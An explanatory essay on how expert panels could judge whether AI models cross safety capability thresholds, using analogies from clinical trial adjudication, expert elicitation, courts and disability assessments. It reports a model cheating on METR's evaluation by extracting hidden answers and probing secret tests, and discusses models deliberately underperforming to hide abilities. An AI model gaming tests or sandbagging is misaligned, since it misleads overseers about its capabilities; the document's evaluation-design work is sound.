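When a hospital reports a possible heart attack, staff collect the records and remove anything that reveals whether the patient received the drug or a placebo. Typically, two specialists then review the file separately and record whether the event meets the definition. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, the case might go to a third specialist or to the full committee, depending on the charter.

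Reviewers often give their reasons on a short form that lists the parts of the definition. A court would expect much fuller reasons, but the form makes it easy to see where reviewers disagree. If one reviewer ticked "chest pain" and the other didn't, they can go back to the same page of the hospital notes.

This procedure is the closest of those described here to applying a capability threshold to a set of test runs. Two reviewers could separately read the log of each attempted cyberattack and record whether the model succeeded without human help. They shouldn't know which developer built the model or what the developer's team concluded, although they may be able to guess. Blinding is also imperfect in medicine, where a distinctive side effect recorded in a patient's notes can reveal which drug they received.

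A committee also can't judge an event that nobody sends it. Some trials therefore automatically refer every patient with a high troponin reading for review. An AI panel could require the logs of all attempts that got past a certain stage, so that the developer doesn't choose which ones the panel sees.

### Delphi, IDEA and weighted averages

Endpoint reviewers mostly answer yes or no. Structured elicitation is a group of methods for questions that experts are more comfortable answering with a number or a probability.

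Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, and a coordinator sends them an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons. They then answer again, usually for two or more rounds. In a study that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs would be needed to cut American arms production by a given amount. The highest answer was about 100 times the lowest in the first round and about twice the lowest by the end, though nobody could check whether the group had converged on the right number.

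Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group by reputation alone. But experts who exchange only written summaries may fail to notice that they've understood the question differently. The IDEA protocol, which researchers in Australia developed largely for environmental and biosecurity problems, adds a conversation. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

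1. Each expert studies the evidence and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate.
2. The group sees all the estimates without names and discusses why they differ.
3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. The facilitator combines the second estimates, usually by averaging them.

Nobody has to agree with anyone else, so the final spread shows how much real disagreement is left.

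The facilitator can also give more weight to experts who did well on seed questions. The two security researchers in the earlier example had calibration scores of 0.83 and 0.001. Suppose their ranges were equally narrow, and the better-calibrated researcher now sees a 70% chance that a model's true success rate is above half, while the other sees a 10% chance. A simple average gives 40%, but weighting by performance gives about 70%, because the better-calibrated researcher gets 99.9% of the weight.

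That could be a big improvement, but it also reduces a panel of two to one expert based on 20 questions. A new AI panel would do better to start with equal weights, record its members' forecasts, and change the weights only when there is enough evidence to justify it.

### Experts who testify together

Courts usually hear each side's expert separately, sometimes days apart. In concurrent evidence, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing", the experts testify together. Australian courts did much to develop this practice.

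The experts normally meet beforehand and write a joint statement of what they agree on, where they disagree and why. In English civil courts, the practice direction on experts lets the judge turn the disagreements into an agenda and ask each expert about every item in turn. The experts can comment on each other's answers and ask each other questions. The lawyers then ask their own questions.

Hot-tubbing leaves the decision to the judge, so it doesn't produce a joint verdict. It is good at exposing disagreements that come from different assumptions. If one expert says a model can't take over a network and another says it can, a few minutes of direct questions may reveal that they gave it different tools. But a fluent speaker can dominate the discussion, so panel members should write down their first estimates before the session starts.

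### The arithmetic of a vote

A panel can be more accurate than any of its members. Suppose that three experts each have an 80% chance of being right about whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that their errors are independent. A majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three experts are each right 80% of the time and judge independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single expert. If they share a single judgement in half of cases and judge independently in the other half, the majority is right 84.8% of the time.

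AI assessors can make the same mistakes for many reasons. They may all rely on the developer's logs, use the same tests or believe the same false assurance about how the developer trained the model. Even when experts judge independently, a majority vote is less accurate than a single expert if each is more likely to be wrong than right. For example, if each of three independent experts has a 40% chance of noticing that a model is deliberately underperforming, a majority will notice only 35.2% of the time.

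The voting rule also determines which mistakes the panel makes. These figures assume three independent experts who are each right 80% of the time, whether or not the model has crossed the threshold:

| The panel reports a crossing if | Chance of missing a real crossing | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| At least two experts see one | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| At least one expert sees one | 0.8% | 48.8% |
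| All three experts see one | 48.8% | 0.8% |

A developer that requires all its experts to agree that a model has crossed a threshold will miss nearly half of real crossings, even if every expert is honest and competent. Letting any one expert trigger safeguards almost eliminates missed crossings, but it puts unnecessary safeguards on half of the models below the threshold. Which rule is better depends on how harmful each mistake is.

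Panels can also contradict themselves. Suppose a threshold requires a model to take over a network and to do so without human help. One expert thinks the model meets both conditions, another thinks it meets only the first, and a third thinks it meets only the second. A majority then finds that the model meets each condition, but if the panel votes on the threshold as a whole, the model falls below it by two votes to one. The charter should settle in advance which vote counts. Voting on each condition is probably better for AI thresholds, since readers can then see which condition the panel disagreed about.

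### A specimen panel for an AI threshold

Suppose that a model crosses a developer's threshold if it can take over a small company's defended network, without human help, in at least half of attempts. Before anyone tests the invented Model N, the board's safety committee adopts this charter:

The panel has three voting experts from a standing list: one who breaks into networks professionally, one who specialises in elicitation and one who defends the networks of small organisations. A chair with legal training runs the procedure and doesn't vote. Nobody on the panel has tested the model or worked for the developer in the past four years. Before members see results, the chair clears up any vague terms in the question with the committee. Members then receive the logs of every test. The chair removes the testers' names and conclusions, and doesn't tell members the planned release date. Each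 member privately writes down the chance that the model meets the threshold, with reasons. At a hearing, the testers then answer questions together and can reply to evidence against them, and the panel can order more tests. Each member then privately gives a new figure, and the chair averages the three with equal weights. The panel reports the average, each member's figure and its reasons, including why it rejected any tester's result. It can't report that it has ruled out the model meeting the threshold if any member still puts the chance above 10%.

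The developer's team runs 50 attempts, and Model N succeeds in 16 of them, or 32%. An outside company runs another 50 on similar networks, and the model succeeds in 27, or 54%. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in 40. The developer believes the model is below the threshold, and the outside company believes it is probably above.

In their first estimates, the network defender puts the chance that the model crosses the threshold at 25%, the elicitation specialist at 55% and the professional attacker at 85%. At the hearing, the elicitation specialist asks both teams how long they let the model work. The developer stopped each attempt after four hours, while the outside company allowed a full day. The threshold has no time limit, and the model was still working when time ran out in 24 of the 34 failed attempts in the developer's test.

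The panel orders the developer to resume those 24 attempts from where they stopped, with a full day for each. Ten succeed, which raises the developer's total to 26 out of 50, or 52%. Together, the two teams now have 53 successes in 100 attempts. Someone who started with no view about the model's success rate would now think there is a little over a 70% chance that the rate is at least 50%.

In the second round, the attacker says 90%, the elicitation specialist 80% and the defender 55%. The defender is still doubtful because some of the test networks had no one watching for intruders, so she isn't sure they count as "defended". The average is 75%. The panel reports that Model N has probably crossed the threshold, and that the main uncertainty is whether the networks were realistic.

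If the panel had voted on whether a crossing was more likely than not, all three members would have voted the same way. The committee might then have thought the panel was sure, even though one member was close to undecided. If the panel had only chosen between the two teams' results, it might never have discovered the time limit.

### Whether panels are too slow

Developers may object that they release models too often to wait for a panel, and Victoria's experience partly supports them. By law, a Medical Panel there has 60 days to form its opinion and another seven to deliver it. Medical Panels' *Workers' compensation referrals* reports that the opinion usually takes about four weeks after the hearing. Australian Lawyers Alliance's *Medical Panels 2024* (2024) describes significant delays at times in a related scheme for other injuries, sometimes with repeated requests for records from defendants.

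A developer can do much of the work before the model exists, though. It can write the charter, define the vague terms, choose the standing list and check for most conflicts of interest months ahead, and it can pay members to keep certain weeks free. With that settled, a panel like the one for Model N might finish in about two weeks. Testing would take extra time, but the developer has to do much of it anyway.

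A deadline may not be enough. In 2020 Victoria's Court of Appeal held that a Medical Panel's finding was still valid after the legal time limit had passed, according to Moray & Agnew's *Lee Me Ko v Dr Caroline Hall & Ors* (2020). What happens during the delay matters more. When an arbitrator in a Victorian workers' compensation dispute refers a question to a panel, the arbitration stops until the answer arrives, as Workplace Injury Commission's *Medical Panel in Arbitration* explains. An AI developer would have a reason to hand over its logs quickly if its model's release also had to wait for the panel's answer, but a reason to be slow if the release could go ahead on schedule.

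Some cases are too urgent even for a panel that is ready to start. During the pandemic, British tribunals let a judge depart from the usual panel in urgent cases and take advice from non-legal members, provided the advice was recorded and disclosed to the parties (Mental Health Law Online's *Pilot Practice Direction* (2020) summarises the rule). A developer could similarly let one listed expert approve temporary safeguards and convene the full panel afterwards, but pausing a model that is already attacking someone should not require a panel's permission.

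### Expert panels on AI so far

None of the best-known expert panels on AI works like this. The closest was a panel of independent experts that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to in October 2025, which would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). This threshold had consequences, but they were commercial, since some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research depended on the answer. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, concludes that new terms ended the arrangement in April 2026, and doesn't mention the panel ever deciding anything.

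Other panels advise or write reports. Representatives of 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development advise the chair of the *International AI Safety Report* on its content. The report reviews the scientific literature and doesn't rule on particular models. The United Nations also has a scientific panel on AI, which produces annual reports and shorter thematic briefs. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that governments set up the panel without defining its rules of procedure.

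The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed rules for the UN panel before it existed. Reports would include notes of dissent, which would suit a threshold panel well. An advisory council would approve the final text by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. The council could also amend the wording by a two-thirds vote to encourage political support. On a safety threshold, this power would let people who hadn't examined the evidence change "has probably crossed" to "may be approaching", though it may be reasonable for a broad report that governments have to accept.

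## How far experts agree

One Medical Panel rated a worker's eye injuries at 55% and another rated them at 0%, but a single case can't show how often experts disagree that much. Researchers measure this by giving several experts the same cases, keeping them from conferring, and comparing their answers. They have done this with disability claims in at least a dozen countries.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

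*Agreement* is how close experts' answers are when they judge the same case. Two assessors who score a model 40 and 50 differ by ten points. Researchers often summarise agreement with the standard error of measurement, which psychologists also use for IQ scores. Here it measures how much scores vary between experts, rather than between repeats of the test.

*Inter-rater reliability* is how well experts can tell cases apart despite those errors. *Validity* is whether their answers measure what they should.

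The usual measure of reliability for numerical ratings is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the cases:

ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance from experts' errors)

Suppose experts rate several models' hacking ability from 0 to 100. The models' abilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the experts' errors have a standard deviation of 10. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the ICC is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8. If the same experts then rate models whose abilities have a standard deviation of only 10 points, the ICC falls to 100 / (100 + 100), or 0.5, even though their errors are no larger.

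A low ICC can therefore mean either that the experts judge poorly or that the cases are similar. For a model close to a threshold, the size of the error in points is more useful than the ICC, because the decision-maker needs to know whether the model is above or below the threshold, not how it ranks among other models.

For yes-or-no judgements, researchers often use kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

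kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two reviewers might read the logs of 100 attempted cyberattacks and each count ten as successes, with only four in common. They would also agree on 84 failures, so their overall agreement would be 88%. Two reviewers who each picked ten successes at random would agree about 82% of the time, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. If each had counted half the attempts as successes, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

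The reviewers disagreed about 12 of the 16 attempts that either of them counted as a success. When successes are rare and dangerous, agreement on those attempts matters more than the overall agreement rate of 88%.

Experts can also agree and all be wrong. If four teams test the same models without removing the models' safety training, they may give nearly identical scores. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for their scores could be close to 1, because they would be reliably measuring how often each model refuses.

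### Disability assessors in 12 countries

*Inter-rater agreement in evaluation of disability* (Barth, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 23 studies in which health professionals separately rated people's overall capacity for work. Sixteen were set in insurance, where experts consider legal rules and the value judgements behind them, and seven in research, where experts ignore such rules.

| | Insurance settings | Research settings |
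|---|---|---|
| Studies | 16 | 7 |
| Median reliability | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Range | −0.10 to 0.86 | 0.53 to 0.91 |
| Studies with excellent reliability | 2 | 5 |

These figures mix ICCs and kappas, so they are only roughly comparable. The lowest is a negative kappa, which means the experts agreed less often than would be expected by chance.

Medical experts agree less in legal cases than in research studies, possibly because they have to apply a legal standard as well as their medical knowledge. Assessors would be in a similar position if an AI threshold depended on whether a model can "significantly help" a novice. But agreement may also be higher in research studies because they often use standardised interviews and interviewers who have practised together for a long time.

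Reliability was higher in studies where a standardised instrument, such as a fixed rating scale, guided the evaluation (P = 0.006), though other differences between the studies could explain this. Barth and colleagues found no link between reliability and whether the health condition was subjective or chronic, but 23 studies are too few to rule out that doctors disagree more about pain than about a broken leg.

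*The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* (Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues, 2026) describes a German experiment in which 23 psychiatrists received the same file and staged video interview of an imaginary claimant with recurrent depression. Eight found her fully fit for work, ten found her partly fit, and four found her unable to work at all.

### The RELY studies

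The two Swiss RELY studies trained psychiatrists in a structured method to try to improve on results like these. The psychiatrist first asked the claimant about her job and what she felt unable to do in it, then rated specific mental functions and abilities, and finally estimated her remaining capacity for work as a percentage. Insurers calculate benefits from the estimate for alternative work, meaning a suitable job other than the claimant's last one.

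*The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* (Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues, 2019) reports the main results of two studies in which four trained psychiatrists rated each claimant. One psychiatrist interviewed the claimant, and the other three separately watched a video of the interview and read a summary of the medical file. The first study had 30 real claimants and the second had 40, including 15 whose videos came from the first.

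The psychiatrists in RELY 1 had three training sessions, but changes in government administration delayed the study, and they made their ratings an average of 404 days after training. Those in RELY 2 had twice as many hours of training, practised applying the rating rules consistently, and made their ratings an average of 41 days later.

| Capacity for alternative work | RELY 1 | RELY 2 |
|---|---|---|
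| ICC (95% confidence interval) | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.60) | 0.44 (0.25 to 0.59) |
| Standard error of measurement | 24.6 points | 19.4 points |
| Pairs of ratings within 25 points of each other | 61.6% | 73.6% |
| Claimants who received both 0% and 100% | 5 | 0 |

The error fell by about a fifth but was still far larger than the people who rely on these ratings want. In an earlier survey of more than 600 Swiss psychiatrists, lawyers, judges and insurers, three-quarters of the psychiatrists thought two experts' ratings should differ by no more than 25 points, and three-quarters of the other respondents set the limit at 20 points or lower.

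Kunz and colleagues compared these limits with the results by converting them to standard errors. About 95% of differences between two ratings should be smaller than 1.96 × √2 times the standard error, so a 25-point limit requires a standard error of no more than 9 points. The standard error in RELY 2 was 19.4 points, which corresponds to a limit of about 54 points. One psychiatrist could therefore rate a claimant at 30% and another at 80%, and the difference would still be within the expected range.

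Reliability didn't improve between RELY 1 and RELY 2, because the differences between claimants shrank along with the errors. In RELY 1 the variance between claimants was 457 and the error variance was 603, giving an ICC of 0.43. In RELY 2 the figures were 292 and 378, giving an ICC of 0.44. The psychiatrists in RELY 2 rated fewer claimants as completely fit or completely unfit for alternative work. Experts who all avoid extreme answers will differ from each other by fewer points even if they are no better at telling claimants apart.

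The extra training may not fully explain the smaller error either. The studies did not randomly assign psychiatrists to the two kinds of training, and the 15 reused videos were the ones in which the interviewer had best followed the method. The raters in RELY 2 may have agreed more closely partly because they saw better interviews. Neither study had an untrained group, so it is unclear whether the structured method helped in either one.

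The psychiatrists were confident even when they disagreed. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their certainty about alternative work at 7.2 on average in RELY 1 and 7.4 in RELY 2. A safety committee that hears from only one assessor shouldn't take her confidence as a sign that others would agree.

### What the psychiatrists did with the method

The interviewers in RELY 1 mostly didn't follow their training. In *Functional Interviewing Was Associated With Improved Agreement Among Expert Psychiatrists*, von Allmen, Kedzia and colleagues (2020) transcribed the first hour of each of the 30 interviews, divided the text into 40,010 short fragments, and counted how many concerned each topic in the method. The median number of fragments from the psychiatrist was zero for each of three central topics: whether the claimant thought she could do her old tasks, whether she could do other suitable tasks,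 and what conditions she would need. Yet ten of the 12 interviewers later said they had used the method.

The researchers split the interviews into 15 that covered more of the work-related topics and 15 that covered fewer. The standard error was 20.6 points in the first group and 28.1 in the second. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.2 to 15.1 points, so the benefit of covering more topics could be large or almost nothing. Reliability was about the same in both groups, at 0.38 and 0.40.

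Experts may have agreed less about claimants in the low-coverage group because those claimants were harder to judge, rather than because questions were missing. A psychiatrist who had read an alarming medical file may have seen little point in asking about work, and claimants in this group did receive lower ratings, averaging 46% against 63%.

The 2026 analysis by Kunz and colleagues pooled 280 ratings of 55 claimants from both studies to find where the disagreement began. Psychiatrists agreed no more on specific functions than on overall work capacity. The ICC was 0.46 for mental functions such as memory and energy, 0.26 for abilities needed in alternative work, such as endurance and flexibility, and 0.45 for overall capacity for alternative work. Kunz and colleagues had expected more agreement on the specific functions, because psychiatrists are experts in mental health, not in jobs.

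Dividing a vague question into smaller ones doesn't necessarily make the answers more reliable. A panel that votes on each condition of an AI threshold will learn where its members disagree, but they also need a clear definition of each condition and practice on shared examples.

The psychiatrists also differed in how they converted the specific ratings into the final percentage. When a claimant's limitations for alternative work averaged 1, or "mild", their estimates of her work capacity ranged from 5% to 100%. The manual defined a mild limitation as one that doesn't affect work capacity, so Kunz and colleagues treat estimates below 100% in such cases as mistakes.

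That seems too strict. The score averages 13 abilities, so a claimant with only five moderate and three mild limitations would also average 1. Under the same manual, moderate limitations affect work capacity. Still, this is unlikely to explain the whole range from 5% to 100%.

Kunz and colleagues mainly blame insufficient training and a failure to check whether the psychiatrists followed the rules, but they accept that the rating instrument may not work. A developer that gives outside assessors a test protocol can avoid some of this uncertainty by checking the logs to see whether the assessors followed it. Asking the assessors may not be enough, since the RELY interviewers' own accounts would have been misleading.

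### Agreement about a written argument

Experts disagree when they assess written reports, as well as when they assess people. In *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues (2019) asked 19 German physicians to review the same 20 medical reports on people claiming disability pensions. The physicians had taken a two-day course and practised on three other reports.

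The most important question was whether a report's argument held together. Reviewers could answer that it had no gaps, gaps they could bridge themselves, or gaps they couldn't bridge. On average, only 47% of their answers matched. Kendall's W, which measures how similarly reviewers rank the same items, was 0.39 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

Judging whether an AI system meets a safety threshold is similar to reviewing a developer's risk report. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research partly because it knew of evidence that Anthropic hadn't included, which filled a gap in the argument. A reviewer who had never tested the model might not have been able to fill that gap. Some disagreement between reviewers may therefore reflect differences in what they know, which is a good reason to ask them which gaps they filled and how.

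The German results also show how percentage agreement can mislead. Reviewers agreed 89% of the time on whether a report applied accepted medical knowledge, but W was only 0.27, probably because nearly all the reports did, leaving few differences to detect. Agreement on whether a report used the standard form was lower, at 83%, but W was much higher, at 0.89.

### How many experts a panel needs

Averaging several experts' ratings reduces the effect of their individual errors. The Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts the reliability of an average of *k* raters from the reliability of one rater, *r*:

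reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With an ICC of 0.44, as in RELY 2, three raters would give:

3 × 0.44 / (1 + 2 × 0.44) = 1.32 / 1.88 = 0.70

Five experts would give about 0.80, and reaching 0.90 would take 12. The three-member panels common in tribunals would be a large improvement on a single expert, but each additional member helps less than the one before.

The same approach can be used to estimate how many raters the Swiss survey would need. Averaging their ratings divides the standard error by the square root of the number of raters, so five psychiatrists would reduce it from 19.4 points to 8.7, just within the 9 points that a 25-point limit allows. Meeting the 20-point limit would require eight psychiatrists.

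All these figures assume that the experts' errors are independent. In RELY they weren't fully independent, because all four psychiatrists relied on the same interview with each claimant. If the interviewer made a claimant seem sicker than she was, all four ratings could be too low, and the calculation would count that shared error as a real difference between claimants.

Suppose that 92 of the 292 units of variance between claimants in RELY 2 came from the interviews. (The 92 is invented, since nobody measured the real figure.) The average of 12 raters would then reflect the claimants' real differences with a reliability of about 0.62, not 0.90. Even an unlimited number of raters couldn't raise the reliability above 200 / 292, or 0.68.

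A second set of tests by a different team may be more useful to a panel judging an AI system than several extra people reading the first set of results. The extra readers can correct each other's judgement, but they can't discover what the model would have done with better tools or more time.

### Whether a second reading changes a trial's result

Researchers can use clinical trials to check whether disagreement between experts affects the final conclusion, by comparing an endpoint committee's judgements with those of the doctors at the hospitals. Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, a 2016 systematic review, combined 47 trials with 275,078 patients to see whether the committees changed the estimated effects of treatments.

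For each trial, the reviewers calculated the odds ratio, which compares the odds of an event with and without the treatment. They did this once with the hospitals' judgements and once with the committee's, then divided the first result by the second. A ratio of 1 means that the committee made no difference. The combined ratio was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.04.

On average, then, the independent reading didn't change the estimated effect. The picture is less clear when hospital staff knew which treatment each patient had received:

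| Hospital assessors | How the committee got its cases | Trials | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the treatment | Various | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Knew the treatment | Hospital assessors identified them | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |
| Knew the treatment | Found independently of those assessors | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |

A ratio below 1 means that the hospital assessors made the new treatment look better than the committee did. All three intervals include 1, but the groups differed by more than chance would easily explain (P = 0.03). With only two trials in the last group, this is little more than a reason for suspicion. It fits the idea that a committee can correct biased assessors only if the assessors don't choose what it sees.

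Cancer trials in which everyone knows who is getting the drug give mixed evidence on expert agreement. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* reports that local investigators and central reviewers reached slightly different estimates of how treatment affected the time before patients' cancer worsened or they died, but found no sign of a difference for how often tumours shrank.

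Experts may disagree about many individual patients without changing a trial's overall result. In a stroke trial in nine European countries, local and central assessors gave different disability scores in 25.8% of cases, according to *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale*. The trial found no clear effect for any of its three drugs, whichever scores the researchers used. But that result was fairly easy to preserve, because random scoring mistakes tend to hide real effects, and these drugs may not have had any.

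The Cochrane result offers developers little reassurance, because it comes from trials, which compare two groups. If hospitals count 10% too many heart attacks in both groups, the comparison hardly changes. A test against a capability threshold usually has no second group. If reviewers count 10% too many successful attacks, a model that succeeds 46% of the time will appear to succeed 51% of the time, and so appear to cross a 50% threshold. The Cochrane result is more relevant to a human uplift study, which does have two groups, if the graders don't know who had the model's help.

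### One set of runs, three answers

No published study appears to have measured how far several assessors agree when they separately judge the same AI model against the same safety threshold. METR has assessed models that developers had also assessed, but it often read the developer's argument first or used some of the developer's evidence. Nobody can yet confidently give an ICC or a kappa for judgements about AI thresholds.

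The closest substitute is a case where one team got very different results from a single set of tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The test has more than 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

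METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its early submissions that revealed details of the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

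| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement, and all three rules have problems. Counting an attempt as a success when the model stole the answer is too generous, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the task. Counting it as a failure may underrate the model, which might have been able to do the task without stealing the answer. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a capable model. The top of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

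If a developer had set a threshold at 24 hours, the best estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it under METR's usual rule and above it under either of the others. Ten assessors who all followed the usual rule would agree on 11.3 hours, and ten who all counted cheating as success would agree on a figure above 270 hours. Their agreement would show that they had used the same rule, but not that the rule was right for the threshold. Stealing the answer is probably a failure if the threshold is about doing research, but it might be evidence of the dangerous ability if the threshold is about breaking into computer systems.

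METR didn't believe that GPT-5.6 Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so a second assessor who relied on them would add little independent evidence.

A study like RELY would be feasible for AI and could avoid one of its weaknesses. In RELY, only one psychiatrist interviewed each claimant, so the study couldn't show how much the opinions depended on who did the interview. For AI, four teams could each test the same model, then read the logs from all four sets of tests without seeing the other teams' conclusions, which would produce 16 opinions. If the opinions varied mainly with who ran the tests, the field would need better agreement on how to elicit a model's abilities. If they varied mainly with who read the logs, the more likely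 problem would be the threshold's wording or the assessors' training. The organisers could also repeat the exercise on models in which they had planted abilities, to measure how often the teams were right.

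## How the decision-maker should weigh expert evidence

Nobody has measured how far assessors agree about AI thresholds, so a safety committee has to rule without being able to look up how much to trust an assessor's report. Before it weighs the report, it needs to know how sure it has to be and which side it must rule against if the evidence is inconclusive.

### Burden and standard of proof

The *burden of proof* determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle a question. In a US disability claim, a warehouse worker has the burden on the first four of the agency's five questions. If her file doesn't show whether she could still do her old job, she loses. On the fifth question, the burden shifts to the agency, which has to show that there are other jobs she could do.

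The *standard of proof* is how sure the decision-maker must be. American civil courts mostly ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court chose a standard between the two, "clear and convincing" evidence, for committing someone to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely. The Court found the ordinary civil standard too low because the patient's liberty was at stake, but it didn't require proof beyond reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatrists can rarely be that certain. A developer would have the same difficulty proving beyond reasonable doubt that its model was safe.

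The right standard follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that a model has crossed a threshold. The committee should hold the model back if

*p* × cost of a wrong release > (1 − *p*) × cost of a wrong delay

If a wrong release is *R* times as costly as a wrong delay, the cut-off for *p* is 1 / (1 + *R*):

| A wrong release costs | Hold the model back if the chance of a crossing is above |
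|---|---|
| The same as a wrong delay | 50% |
| 4 times as much | 20% |
| 19 times as much | 5% |
| 99 times as much | 1% |

Criminal law uses the same arithmetic in the other direction. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when it is more than about 91% sure.

A low cut-off has much the same effect as putting the burden of proof on the developer, but their effects differ when nobody has tested the model. Suppose that, based on past trends alone, a model seems to have a 3% chance of crossing the threshold. A committee with a 5% cut-off could release the model untested. If the developer had the burden of proof, it would have to produce some evidence first.

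The developer is also a poor choice to set the cut-off. Suppose a wrong release would do $19 billion of damage and a wrong delay would cost $1 billion, all borne by the developer. For society, the cut-off should be 5%. But if the developer expects to pay for only $1 billion of the damage, its own cut-off is 50%. Its officers could be honest about the evidence and still release models they shouldn't.

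### One expert report, two decisions

Suppose a committee thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. It hires an expert who reports "not crossed" for 95% of models that are really below the line, and for 20% of models that are really above it. Out of 1,000 such models, she would report:

| | 100 models above the line | 900 models below the line |
|---|---|---|
| "Not crossed" | 20 | 855 |
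| "Crossed" | 80 | 45 |

The expert reports that this model hasn't crossed the threshold. Of the 875 models that get this answer, 20 have crossed it, so the chance that this model has crossed falls from 10% to 2.3%. This is below the 5% cut-off, so the committee should release the model.

Now suppose that models above the line tend to hide their ability in tests, so that she misses 60% of them instead of 20%. She then answers "not crossed" for 915 models, 60 of which are above the line. Her answer lowers the chance that a model is above the line only to 6.6%, so the committee should hold the model back, even though her report could be word for word the same in both cases.

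The decision changes once the expert's miss rate passes 45%. A committee that was unsure whether such models hide their ability could treat the miss rate as a weighted average of 20% if they don't and 60% if they do. On these figures, it would hold the model back only if it put the probability of hiding above about 63%, so a vague worry about sandbagging isn't enough to reverse the decision.

The starting figure of 10% matters just as much. If the committee had started at 25%, the expert's report would have left the chance above 5% even with the lower miss rate. A developer that wants to release can therefore win approval by arguing for a low starting figure, so the committee should record its figure before the expert reports.

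A second expert helps only if she would make different mistakes from the first. If each expert misses 60% of dangerous models, their errors are independent, and both report "not crossed", the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 4.2%, just low enough for a release. If the same trick fools both of them and they raise the same false alarms, the chance stays at 6.6%, where it was after the first report.

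Miss rates can also rise because assessors want to keep their access to companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies "to let us back in". An assessor who tones down bad news will miss more threshold crossings, however good her tests are.

Nobody knows these rates for real AI assessors, so a committee would have to use rough ranges. It can still find out whether its decision depends on a number it can't defend, and which answers it can't use. With a cut-off of 5%, for example, it couldn't use Anthropic's staff survey, because the lowest option was a chance under 50%.

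### Supportability and consistency

American disability officials don't calculate miss rates for doctors. When they still deferred to treating doctors, a judge could disregard one only for "specific and legitimate" reasons backed by substantial evidence, according to a federal appeals court opinion on FindLaw.

The current rule is Social Security Administration's *How we consider and articulate medical opinions and prior administrative medical findings* (2022). It makes two factors the most important:

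- **Supportability** is how well the doctor's own evidence and explanations back up the opinion.
- **Consistency** is how well the opinion fits the evidence from everyone else in the claim, including people who aren't medical professionals.

Say the warehouse worker's doctor writes that she can't sit for more than 20 minutes, and attaches a scan and notes from four examinations. A consultant who has only read her file thinks she can sit for six hours. The official asks what each doctor bases their figure on, then checks both figures against the physiotherapist's notes and her former supervisor's account. He must explain in his decision how he considered the support for each opinion and its consistency with the other evidence. If he finds the two opinions equal in both respects, he must also explain how he considered the other factors that persuaded him.

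The agency stopped deferring to treating doctors but widened its duty to explain, announcing in the Federal Register (2017) that officials would describe how they considered opinions from all medical sources. Under this system, a judge can reject treating doctors' opinions. In another appeals court opinion on FindLaw, a claimant named Cropper argued only that the judge had wrongly analysed the opinions of the people treating him. The district court held that substantial evidence supported the judge's view that those opinions were unpersuasive, and the appeals court agreed.

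Most of the rule's factors work for AI assessors with little change:

| Factor | What to ask about an assessor's opinion |
|---|---|
| Supportability | Has she supplied the logs, and do they bear on the written criterion? |
| Consistency | Does her opinion fit other teams' tests and what the model has done in use? |
| Relationship | How long did she have the model, and did she test it herself or only read about it? |
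| Specialisation | Is the question within her field? |
| Familiarity with the case | Has she seen the other evidence, and does she understand the threshold? |
| Later evidence | Has the developer retrained the model since she wrote? |

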